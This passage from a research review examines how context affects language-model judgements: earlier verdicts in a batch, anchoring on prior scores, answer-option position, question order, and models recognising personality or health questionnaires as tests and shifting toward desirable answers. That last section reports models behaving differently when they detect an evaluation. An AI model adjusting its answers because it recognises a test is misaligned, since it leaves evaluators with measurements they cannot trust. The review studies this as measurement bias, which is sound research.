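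This is unlikely to be a misprint in the definition. Temkit lists five borderline comments on which histories of ten mostly-"no" judgements had the largest effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model. One reads "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" The model called this comment inappropriate ten times out of ten in isolation, but appropriate ten times out of ten after the history. The table gives this change a score of −1, and Temkit correctly describes it as a move away from the history.

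A separate test of token probabilities supports the same conclusion. In isolation, GPT-4.1 Nano had a 0.13 probability of beginning its answer with "Yes", and both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories raised this figure. Both also raised the probability for Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 0.14. This test is weaker evidence because a history also shows the model that answers begin with "Yes" or "No", so the probability of "Yes" could rise just because the model stops opening with some other word. The June 2026 revision includes the test on Llama but still says that models follow their histories.

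The same mistake affects another of the study's findings. Temkit reports that models follow a history when it agrees with the correct answer to the current item (+0.055) and resist it when it disagrees (−0.116). A general rise in "yes" answers produces both results. Borderline items counted as "yes" items, and answers to clearly bad items hardly changed. Agreement therefore mostly meant a "yes" item after a "yes" history, and disagreement a "yes" item after a "no" history. A rise in "yes" answers counts as following the history in the first case (a positive score) and resisting it in the second (a negative score).

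### Any history, or its direction

Having a history still has an effect after this correction. Averaged over the three kinds of history, it raised the share of "yes" answers by about 9 points. The direction of the history seems to matter less, and its effect seems to be the opposite of what Temkit claimed. The models said "yes" 6 points less often after mostly-"yes" histories than after mostly-"no" ones. For borderline items, Temkit's regression coefficients imply a rise of 21 points after mostly-"no" histories, 16 after an even split and 4 after mostly-"yes" histories. This pattern is repulsion, but it is only a promising lead because Temkit did not test for it specifically and it rests on only 63 items.

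Even if the repulsion is real, the models' earlier answers may not have caused it. The answers in the histories were correct, so a history of mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad code, unacceptable comments or unhealthy meals. Those items could have shifted the models' standards regardless of the answers. Armstrong avoided this problem by changing the answer but not the question.

Temkit's revised version adds a control in which GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano's score was −0.05 after the factual questions, which is not significantly different from zero, and −0.30 after 50 evenly split judgements. Llama's scores were −0.18 and −0.45. Most of the shift therefore requires a history of judgements, not just a long conversation. Temkit attributes the difference to the polarity of the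 history, but an evenly split history has no polarity.

Uncertain judgements were the easiest to change. The average score was −0.041 for items on which a model had given the same answer all ten times in isolation, and −0.135 for the items on which it had been most divided. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift, but chance produces part of it. If a model says "yes" half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by chance by about 18 points on average. The average scores are stronger evidence because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.

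Lengthening the history from 5 to 50 judgements made almost no difference. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five, so the shift might be complete after one judgement. Llama 3.2 3B is a partial exception. Its probability of starting with "Yes" rose by 4 points between 5 and 50 judgements when the history was mostly "no", and by 13 points when it was mostly "yes".

Temkit also placed five biased judgements at the start of a 50-item history, at the end, or spread throughout, and filled the other places with evenly split judgements. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively. The same two models averaged about −0.38 on the same code after 50 evenly split judgements, so the five biased ones had no visible effect. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant, but the experiment could not have shown where biased judgements matter most.

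### A batch sorted from good to bad

Temkit wrote the histories in the main experiment. In a further test, three models created their own histories by judging all 21 items of a domain in one conversation. The seven clearly good items came first, then the seven borderline ones, then the seven clearly bad ones. The probability of "no" rose from 0.07 near the beginning to 1.0 at position 14 and stayed there. Temkit describes this as drift, in which each answer makes the next one more biased.

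The order of the items explains the rise just as well. Temkit counts positions from zero, so the clearly bad items begin at position 14. A model that judged every item in isolation would say "no" to few of the first seven, some of the next seven and all of the last seven. If those shares were 0%, 50% and 100%, the rank correlation between position and "no" would be 0.94, compared with the 0.86 that Temkit reports. The study's main text presents the rise as the effect of the model's own history, although an appendix notes that the design cannot separate drift from the difficulty of the items.

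The comparison with isolated answers does not reveal drift either. Over the whole sorted batch, the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.31), although opposite shifts early and late could have cancelled out. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the answers differed from the isolated ones, but with no significant trend by position. The mixed order is the fairer test of drift because late items are no more likely to deserve a "no" than early ones.

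### Carry-over without recognising a test

Armstrong's results can be explained without assuming that the models recognised an evaluation and changed their answers as the batch went on. Both conversations in each comparison have the same survey prompt, the same two questions and the same one-word format, so any signs of a test appear in both. Only the inserted answer differs, and answering Yes to whether chess is a sport is no more typical of a test than answering No. The base models, which had not been trained to behave as assistants, also showed carry-over.

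Test recognition is a more plausible explanation in Temkit's comparison, because a question after 50 judgements looks more like a test than an isolated question does, and a model that noticed the long series could conceivably become more lenient. But 50 unrelated factual questions look at least as much like a test, and they shifted the answers far less than 50 judgements did.

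## Anchors, shifting standards and position effects

The histories that Temkit gave to models differed from an empty context in several ways at once, each of which can alter a judgement by itself. They showed the model earlier verdicts, which can cause anchoring, where a number already in view pulls a later numerical judgement towards it. They gave the model other items to compare with the current one, which can shift its standards. They also moved the current item further down the prompt, which can produce a position effect.

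Suppose a model gives a summary 4 out of 5 in isolation, but 3 out of 5 when it is the tenth summary in a batch. A researcher could test for anchoring by changing the nine earlier scores but not the summaries. To test for a shifting standard, the researcher could keep the scores and replace those nine summaries with better or worse ones. Moving the tenth summary elsewhere in the batch comes closest to testing for a position effect, although it also changes which summaries precede it.

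The direction of the change also helps show which effect is at work. Low earlier scores should lower the next score if they act as an anchor, whereas weak neighbouring items should raise it by making the current item look better. Weak items usually get low scores, so in an ordinary batch the two effects may partly cancel out.

### A score already in view

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in people. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

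Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in models that grade text. Their experiment copies a common workflow in which a text that fails is revised and sent back to the judge, sometimes with the old score attached. They used 20 texts that GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. Eight other models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

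The texts stayed the same in all three conditions. In the baseline condition, the judge's prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which was a random number between 0 and 3.99 presented as genuine. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and obtained 185,271 usable scores.

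Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the baseline. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.03 and 0.27 for five others. Llama-3.1-8B's drop of 0.01 was indistinguishable from zero. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. Some of these averages are imprecise because there were only 20 texts. The interval for Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average drop, for example, runs from 0.25 to 1.14 points.

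None of these results isolates the effect of the number. The third condition differs from the second by an attempt number as well as a score, and the layout of the added block changes too. Every prior score was also below the pass mark, so a judge could have marked the text down because it had already failed, regardless of how low the score was. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in it.

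Varying the size of the prior score gives some indication of whether the number itself matters. If a judge mixes its own score s with an anchor a, giving weight w to the anchor, its answer is

(1 − w)s + wa

The answer then rises by w for each extra point on the anchor and falls below the judge's own score by w(s − a). In a follow-up test, GPT-4.1 scored one summary with prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 as anchors. Its answers rose by 0.27 per point on the anchor. Its baseline score was 4.25 and the anchors averaged 2.48, so the formula gives a drop of 0.47. The actual drop was 0.43, about what a pull towards the anchor would produce.

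A creative-writing text seemed to show the opposite. The probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 0.07 to 1.00 when the extra block appeared, and the size of the prior score made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like response, meaning that the presence of the block matters more than the number. However, the first digit is a coarse measure. The average score with the block was 4.36, so the model was using decimals, and a rise from 4.2 to 4.6 would not change the first digit.

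Evidence in the summary also suggests that something besides the number affected the answers. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores and attempt numbers, its answers no longer rose with the prior score, but they were still 0.46 below the baseline. Asking for a step-by-step analysis made the answers rise more steeply with the prior score and fall further below the baseline.

A test with labels shows more clearly whether the content of an earlier judgement affects the model's answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 campaign messages that an earlier classifier had sorted correctly into one of three categories, and attached one of the two wrong categories to each as if it were the earlier judgement. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, and its agreement with the attached category rose by 7.3 points. Nearly all of the net change therefore went to the attached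 category, whereas the additional errors should have spread over both wrong categories if the added text had only made the model less certain.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, included a matched comparison, which the numerical experiment lacked. They tested three systems that return a choice or a score directly instead of writing text. Each request contained a previous automated judgement, in the same format, that placed the text at either the top or the bottom of the scale. The favourable version raised scores for all three systems on all three tasks, by 0.8% to 19.1% of the scale's range. The content of the earlier judgement clearly affected these systems' scores, though ordinary chat models might respond differently.

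### Several scores in one answer

A judge's own earlier scores can also act as anchors. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human judges. A summary can be well organised and still get the facts wrong, so the high correlation suggests that GPT-4 was hardly judging the two qualities separately.

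Stureborg and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, since each score becomes input to the next. Another possible explanation is a halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression tends to influence every specific rating. This could produce a high correlation even if GPT-4 scored each quality in a separate request. Comparing the correlation within one output to the correlation across separate requests would show how much each effect contributes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures the halo effect in essay scoring against trained human raters.

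*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared asking questions jointly with asking them separately, in a task that involved describing business models. The scores differed significantly on many criteria. Asking for everything at once can therefore change the scores, but that doesn't necessarily mean they become more strongly correlated.

Stureborg and colleagues also varied the order of the four qualities, this time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and expert scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. Later scores were somewhat less accurate, as anchoring would predict, but they also had more text in front of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier scores from that of position.

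### Standards set by the neighbours

In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues found that people who first saw irrelevant documents rated later documents as more relevant. Researchers call this threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the threshold for the rest. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with language models that are now several generations old.

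The experiment used ten search queries and a collection of passages that human assessors had already graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each batch began with four or eight passages, either all graded 0 or all graded 3, followed by four or eight passages graded 2 that were the same in both versions. For a query about the length of a flea's life cycle, an OpenAI model that the paper calls both GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the later passages in the shortest batches an average grade of 0.88 after highly relevant passages and 1.74 after irrelevant ones. Across all ten queries, the averages were 1.08 and 1.67.

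If the model graded the irrelevant passages correctly, it had just written a series of zeros, and anchoring should then have lowered the next scores. Contrast with the neighbouring passages better explains why the scores were higher. It is unclear whether the order of the passages mattered, because the model could read the whole batch before it wrote any scores, and Chen and colleagues always put the contrasting passages first. The same effect might have appeared with those passages at the end.

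Llama-2-70B showed the contrast in the shortest batches, with averages of 1.65 and 2.04, but seemed to reverse it in the longest ones, with averages of 1.75 and 1.70. Chen and colleagues suggest that anchoring may have taken over. However, the difference of 0.05 barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) in one of twelve comparisons, so it is safer to conclude that the contrast disappeared.

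Newer models also show a form of contrast when making a series of decisions. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and asked them to accept or reject each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Part of that gap would exist even if the model ignored everything it had already read. Each batch contains a fixed set of proposals, so after a good one, the rest are slightly worse on average. If a model accepted the same proposals in every batch, acceptances would still be 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points, rarer after an acceptance than after a rejection. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that estimates the quality of each proposal, and all three judges were still less likely to accept a proposal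 after accepting the previous one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a previous acceptance cut the odds by about 65%.

The statistical model predicts each verdict from the previous one, but a judge that raised its standard after a strong proposal would produce much the same pattern, since judges usually accept strong proposals. The study of asylum judges had the same problem. A judge might also be trying to keep its overall acceptance rate at a reasonable level. Changing the earlier verdicts but not the proposals, as Armstrong did with yes-or-no answers, would help to separate these explanations.

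### How comparison changes the use of a scale

Neighbouring items can also change how a model spreads its answers over a scale. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg do not treat these self-reports as evidence that models have feelings.

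In the single condition, each amount had its own prompt. In the memory condition, the model rated one amount at a time, but the prompt also contained its previous trials and answers. In the joint condition, the model saw all the amounts in a numbered list and returned a numbered list of ratings. Nine chat models took part in the single condition, and two of them, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, completed all three conditions.

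Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a curve. For a gain of x pounds, the rating is

r = βx^ρ

The scale β is the rating for a gain of £1, and the exponent ρ determines the shape of the curve. If ρ is 1, a gain of £10 gets ten times the rating of a gain of £1. As ρ approaches 0, every gain gets nearly the same rating. Losses have their own scale and exponent. The table gives the range of exponents for the two models and what the gambling exponents imply for a tenfold increase in the amount.

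| Condition | Exponent, gambling | Exponent, stock trading | Rating of £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as high |
| Memory | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as high |
| Joint | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as high |

The stock-trading version replaced pounds with percentage changes in a share price, and the exponents rose in the same order. In both versions, ratings became more proportional as the models had more to compare with.

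Marks and Vollberg suggest this happens because a model shown other amounts can calibrate its ratings against them, which it cannot do with an isolated question. Gemini-3-flash, which was tested only in the single condition, rated gains of £2 or less at about three-quarters of the maximum, which left little room to rate larger gains higher. A pull towards earlier ratings does not explain the result, because mixing every rating with an average of the others would squeeze the ratings together without straightening the curve.

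Marks and Vollberg point out that the joint condition also changes the response format. A model that has to write forty numbers in a row may spread them out because such lists usually look that way. The memory condition keeps one rating per response, and the exponents still rose, so comparison appears to have an effect of its own. The further increase from memory to joint could come from either comparison or the format. Memory prompts are also longer than single ones, and in the gambling version they included earlier choices between bets as well as ratings. Individual results in the memory condition also varied widely around the average, with some simulated participants producing nearly straight lines and others nearly a step.

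Test recognition seems an unlikely explanation for the change. In the gambling version, the system prompt in every condition described the model as a participant in a decision-making study. A list of forty amounts may look even more like an experiment than one amount does, but the prompt already identified the task as a study in both cases.

People also rate options differently when they evaluate them separately than when they evaluate them together, because some quantities are hard to judge without a comparison. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat the isolated ratings as the model's real values and the joint ones as a distortion. The joint ratings may be more useful for learning how a model distinguishes £1 from £10, while the isolated ones are probably better for predicting its reaction to a single win.

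### Option order and option letters

In a multiple-choice test, a model may favour an option because of its position or its letter. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. The researchers asked each question three times with the answer texts in different positions and took a majority vote, which corrected two answers on a separate set of questions. Because D was always the last option, this remedy could reduce the bias without showing whether the letter or the position caused it.

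Agrawal and Mamidi separated the two by presenting pairs of texts in four versions: the original, one with the letters exchanged, one with the positions exchanged, and one with both exchanged. If p is the probability that a system assigns to one particular text, its preference for the first position is

(p_original + p_letters − p_positions − p_both) / 2

The text appears first in the first two versions and second in the other two. In each position, it is labeled once with each letter, so a preference for a letter cancels out.

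The results varied by system and task. When comparing summaries, a system called Jev favoured the second text by 6.1 percentage points. Clef Flash had almost no position preference, but it favoured the letter B by 8.2 points for summaries and the letter A by 8.6 points for jokes. Perplexity Decider favoured the first text when comparing jokes and the second when comparing helpful responses. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

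Other studies disagree about whether an option's letter or its position matters more. *GYROval* describes the direction of option bias as disputed but its size as well established. Removing the letters does not reliably fix the bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models writing their own multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

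Stronger models generally have less of this bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias shrinks as models get larger, and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduces it in almost all of them. Worked examples in the prompt made little difference in DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2, but they increased the bias in a few models, possibly because the correct answers in those examples favoured certain letters. If so, trial history affected the position bias.

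High accuracy can also hide a preference for certain answer positions. A model that reliably answers a question correctly will choose the right option in any position, so the preference only shows when the model is uncertain. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which Tamba detected position bias only where baseline accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Finding no bias on easy questions therefore doesn't show that a model will have none on hard questions, or on opinion questions that have no correct answer.

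Opinion surveys do show large effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its samples and found that the average answer moved towards the later options by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kang cites a test of 18 models on World Values Survey questions in which almost all favoured later options. People answering written surveys tend to favour the options at the top, and *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that no model matched the human pattern on every bias tested.

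### A questionnaire in random order

The order of whole questions can matter even more. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash play Korean adults answering a survey about digital services. Each persona (a fictional person with a stated age, job and background) answered all 36 items in one response. The researchers ran the questionnaire three times in its usual order and once with a different random order for each of 1,141 personas.

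The share of personas who said they watched short-form video rose from 33.4% in the usual order to 60.1% in random order, closer to the 69.8% among real respondents. About 32% of personas changed their answer to this question between the usual and random orders, compared with 14% between two runs in the usual order. The share reporting paid subscriptions rose by 9.6 percentage points and the share reporting use of generative AI by 5.8, which moved both further from the real survey results. None of the eight main indicators differed by more than 2.8 points between runs in the usual order.

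Random order changed both the position of the short-form question and the questions before it. Kim and Cho note that the short-form question normally comes right after questions about streaming services and YouTube. A persona that has just answered those might treat short-form video as something separate and say no, which would be an effect of trial history. But the question might also get fewer yes answers late in a long form, whatever comes before it. The random-order data allow a better test, which would take personas who reached the short-form question at about the same place and compare those who had already answered the YouTube question with those who had not.

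Some models and questionnaires are less sensitive. In *CAPE* (2025), two older GPT models gave stable personality profiles in three different question orders, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied the order of questions about affordable housing near the respondent's home and far from it. The order changed the results for all four models but had no detectable effect on people. The study did not directly compare the sizes of these effects, so it doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive.

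### Trends without history, and history without a trend

Accumulating answers are only one possible cause of a rise or fall in scores across a batch. The items themselves may get better or worse, as they did in Temkit's sorted batch. A model may also treat different parts of a prompt differently, whatever they contain. If it became slightly more lenient with each position in the list, its scores would rise steadily even if no answer influenced another.

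*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, judged more of the criteria in a scoring guide to be satisfied when it checked them all together than when it checked them separately. The size of the increase varied with the criterion's place in the guide. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, changed much less. A criterion's place determines how many verdicts precede it, so the variation alone can't show whether the place itself or the earlier verdicts matter.

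The opposite mistake is to see no trend and conclude that the answers are independent. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of items after a rejection and a share b after an acceptance. If p is the acceptance rate at one position, the rate at the next is

a(1 − p) + bp

The rate settles where the two are equal, at a / (1 + a − b). For Gemini, a is 0.730 and b is 0.666, which gives 0.686 and matches its overall acceptance rate. Each new item shrinks any departure from this level to about 6% of its size, so an unusual rate at the first position would almost disappear by the third. From then on, the average rate is about the same at every position, although each decision still depends on the one before.

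The first item in an ordinary batch is the only one with no earlier verdicts in view. In Li and Ding's fitted model of Claude Haiku 4.5, the odds of accepting a proposal were about 6.5 times as high when it came first as when it followed three rejections. An evaluator could separate the effect of being first from the effect of having no earlier verdicts by opening the prompt with unrelated material, as Temkit did with factual questions.

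### What counterbalancing removes

Counterbalancing means varying the order so that no item benefits from its position. The simplest method is to shuffle the items for every batch and average the results. Over many batches, each item appears about equally often in every position and after every other item. Rotating the items needs fewer batches to put each one in every position exactly equally often, but it mostly keeps the same items next to each other. If four items rotate through the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B comes immediately after A in three of the four.

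A Williams square balances both. For four items, one such square is

- A B D C
- B C A D
- C D B A
- D A C B

Every item appears once in each position and comes directly after every other item exactly once. The design does not balance longer histories, such as which item came two places earlier.

In practice, a Williams square is only modestly better than shuffling. In simulations with six items, Li and Ding found that it raised the chance of identifying the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no detectable difference for a judge modelled on Gemini, whose acceptance rate hardly varied with position. Most of the benefit comes from putting each item first equally often, because judgments in first position are unusual. This matters less in longer batches.

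Averaging over different orders of the answer options reduces order effects but doesn't eliminate them. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites an experiment with lists of 20 options, in which about a third of answers changed with the order. Corrections for label preferences and averaging over rotations reduced that share to 14–18%.

Averages over random orders can also mislead when an evaluator compares groups of items. Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average quality, measured in log-odds, but with much more variation in one. Average acceptance rates favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150. Converting log-odds into probabilities would also distort a comparison of isolated judgements, so sequential dependence is not the main cause. An evaluator who only wants to know which group is accepted more often may not consider this an error.

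Counterbalancing also can't remove the effect of the presence of neighbouring items, as Xie and Alanwar showed with repeated random batches. Marks and Vollberg varied how gains and losses alternated across simulated participants, but the joint ratings were still almost linear. Averaging over more orders would estimate that line more precisely, but it would not recover the curve that the same models produced when they rated each amount alone.

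## How a batch of questions reveals a test

Neighbouring items can also show a model what kind of task it is doing. "I worry about things" could come up in any conversation, but next to "I like to go to parties" and "I keep my cool", it looks like part of a personality test. A model that recognises the test may answer differently than if it saw the statement alone. People also sometimes choose test answers that make a good impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding.

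### A personality questionnaire in batches

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for this behaviour in models now several generations old. They had each model rate 100 statements from 1 to 5 to measure the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and cope badly with stress). The score for a trait is the average rating. Some statements are reverse-coded, so agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the neuroticism score. People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits.

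The researchers put between 1 and 20 statements in each prompt and opened a new session for every batch. With a batch size of 1, the model never saw a second statement. With a batch size of 20, it read all 20 and then returned 20 numbers. GPT-4's average scores were:

| Trait | 1 statement per prompt | 20 statements per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
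| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved towards the desirable end, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. A person who improved that much would go from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

Every model's answers shifted in the same direction. When prompts contained 10 statements instead of 1, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Answers from larger and more recent models generally shifted more.

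### What five statements give away

Salecha and colleagues also asked models to identify the source of the statements. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The researchers then gave GPT-4 one statement at a time but told it it was completing a Big Five survey. Its scores shifted about as much as when it saw five statements without being told. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the experiment, co-author Johannes Eichstaedt says that the models "catch on".

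The order of the statements made little difference. The researchers tried the questionnaire's original order, shuffled the statements within each trait, and shuffled all 100 together, and the answers shifted by about the same amount each time. The shift is therefore a batch-size effect, meaning that it depends on how many statements appear together and not on which answer came last.

A rough calculation shows how recognition could build up in this way. Suppose that a personality test is initially 100 times less likely than any other use of the model, and that each statement is five times as likely to appear in a test as elsewhere. After n statements, the odds in favour of a test are

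5ⁿ / 100

The probability of a test is then about 5% after one statement, 56% after three and 97% after five. The numbers are invented, but the order of the statements does not affect the result.

The answers to individual statements may still depend on order. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked personality questions one by one in a single conversation and repeated this with 250 random orders. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question varied by a standard deviation of over 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The models ran at temperature zero, which largely removes random variation, and reordering the questions had an effect only when the conversation history was visible to the model. Salecha and colleagues' result doesn't rule out sequential dependence, because they measured average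 scores, in which such changes can cancel out.

A model's recognition of the survey does not predict the size of the shift in its scores very well either. Claude 3 identified the survey far more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, yet Claude 3 Haiku's scores changed by only 0.29 standard deviations.

Even a single statement contains clues that it is part of a test. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models one questionnaire item and the definition of a trait or value, then asked whether the item measured it. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on average, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. They scored 0.09 for realistic user requests paired with possible replies. The one-statement prompts in Salecha's experiment also asked for a rating from 1 to 5, which people rarely request from a chatbot. Salecha's experiment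 compares weak signs of a test with strong ones, so the full effect of test recognition could be larger than the measured shift.

### Health questionnaires and newer models

The closest replication is O'Malley's *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026). In April 2025, O'Malley tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1, all since replaced by newer models. Each model had to imagine that it was a random member of the public and complete four health questionnaires. It completed each questionnaire 100 times with one item per request and 100 times with all items together. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models.

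| Questionnaire | Items alone | Items together | Published population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0–27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (8 or more is hazardous) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (up to 100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the imagined person was significantly healthier when the items appeared together. Both exceptions concerned alcohol, where GPT-4o's scores barely changed and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking.

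O'Malley calls the pattern social desirability bias, but the population averages suggest another interpretation, because all 14 shifts brought the scores closer to them. The models had to imagine a random member of the public, who is unlikely to have moderate or severe depression, so the answers to the complete questionnaires followed the instruction better. A model that recognises a depression questionnaire might simply use what it knows about typical scores. However, O'Malley includes the averages only for orientation, because the people they describe may differ from the person a model imagines by default.

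Simulated respondents can also give more socially desirable answers than real ones. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found this in all three models it tested, including GPT-4.1-mini, by comparing their answers with those of participants in a 2020 American election survey. Comparing models with real respondents is a better test of desirability bias than comparing two prompt formats, since neither format necessarily produces accurate answers.

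In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), researchers cast newer models as therapy clients and gave them questionnaires either one question per turn or all at once. When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT, running GPT-5-class models, and Grok often recognized it and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini 3.0 often recognized it too but still reported severe symptoms. Recognizing a test therefore doesn't always lead a model to give answers that make a better impression, at least when it is playing a client.

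Detecting a shift toward desirable answers requires comparing a model's answers to a batch of items with its answers to each item alone. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 scored well above the human average on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and well below it on neuroticism. Its extraversion score was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. This desirable profile does not by itself replicate the shift, because GPT-5 may answer this way whether or not it sees other items.

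### Other explanations for the shift

To test whether larger batches made the models more inclined to agree with any statement, Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire twice, once with every statement positively coded and once with every statement reverse-coded. GPT-4's average shift was about 0.8 points on the standard questionnaire, 0.76 on the positive version and 0.37 on the reversed one. They conclude that agreement cannot explain the whole effect, since some of the shift remained on the reversed version, where agreeing made most scores less desirable.

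Agreement also does not explain the three results well. If it added to the shift on positive statements and subtracted from it on reversed ones, the standard mixture of the two should produce a shift between 0.37 and 0.76. The actual shift was slightly larger than both. The reversed version contained negations, which language models sometimes misread, so clumsier wording may have caused part of the reduction.

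A study of 56 models shows how to separate the two tendencies. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe a model's average ratings of positively coded and reverse-coded statements as

R_positive = θ + b
R_reversed = 2m − θ + b

Here θ is the trait, m is the midpoint of the scale and b is a preference for one end of the scale, whatever the statement says. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. If a model gives each kind of statement an average rating of 4 on a five-point scale, its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its preference for high ratings is 1.

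When Meyer and colleagues presented each item in isolation, this preference accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Some models tended to give high ratings and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree would not describe them well. The result is compatible with a shift toward desirable answers in larger batches, because a shift shared by all models would not change the differences between them. But it suggests that isolated answers are a poor guide to a model's "real" personality. Repeating the calculation at each batch size would show whether θ or b changes.

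Another possible cause is that the models keep their answers consistent. Simple copying would not produce the shift, because repeating some answers, as in Kang's account of opinion polls, leaves their average unchanged when the order is random. If the model repeated the number itself, trait scores would move towards the midpoint, because a 4 on a reversed statement counts as a 2. Consistency could cause the shift only if the answers reinforced one another, with a few mildly agreeable answers leading to strongly agreeable ones.

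The models might also use more of the scale when they see items together, as they did when Marks and Vollberg asked them to rate a whole list of wins and losses. This explanation fits GPT-4 fairly well, since four of its five scores were slightly on the desirable side of the midpoint in isolation and moved further from it in larger batches. But its extraversion score started at the midpoint of 3.00, where stretching the ratings would have left it, and rose to 3.74. Stretching would also have raised the anxiety scores of O'Malley's imagined people, because all four models scored above the midpoint of 10.5 when they saw the items one at a time. Instead, all four scored below it when they saw the items together.

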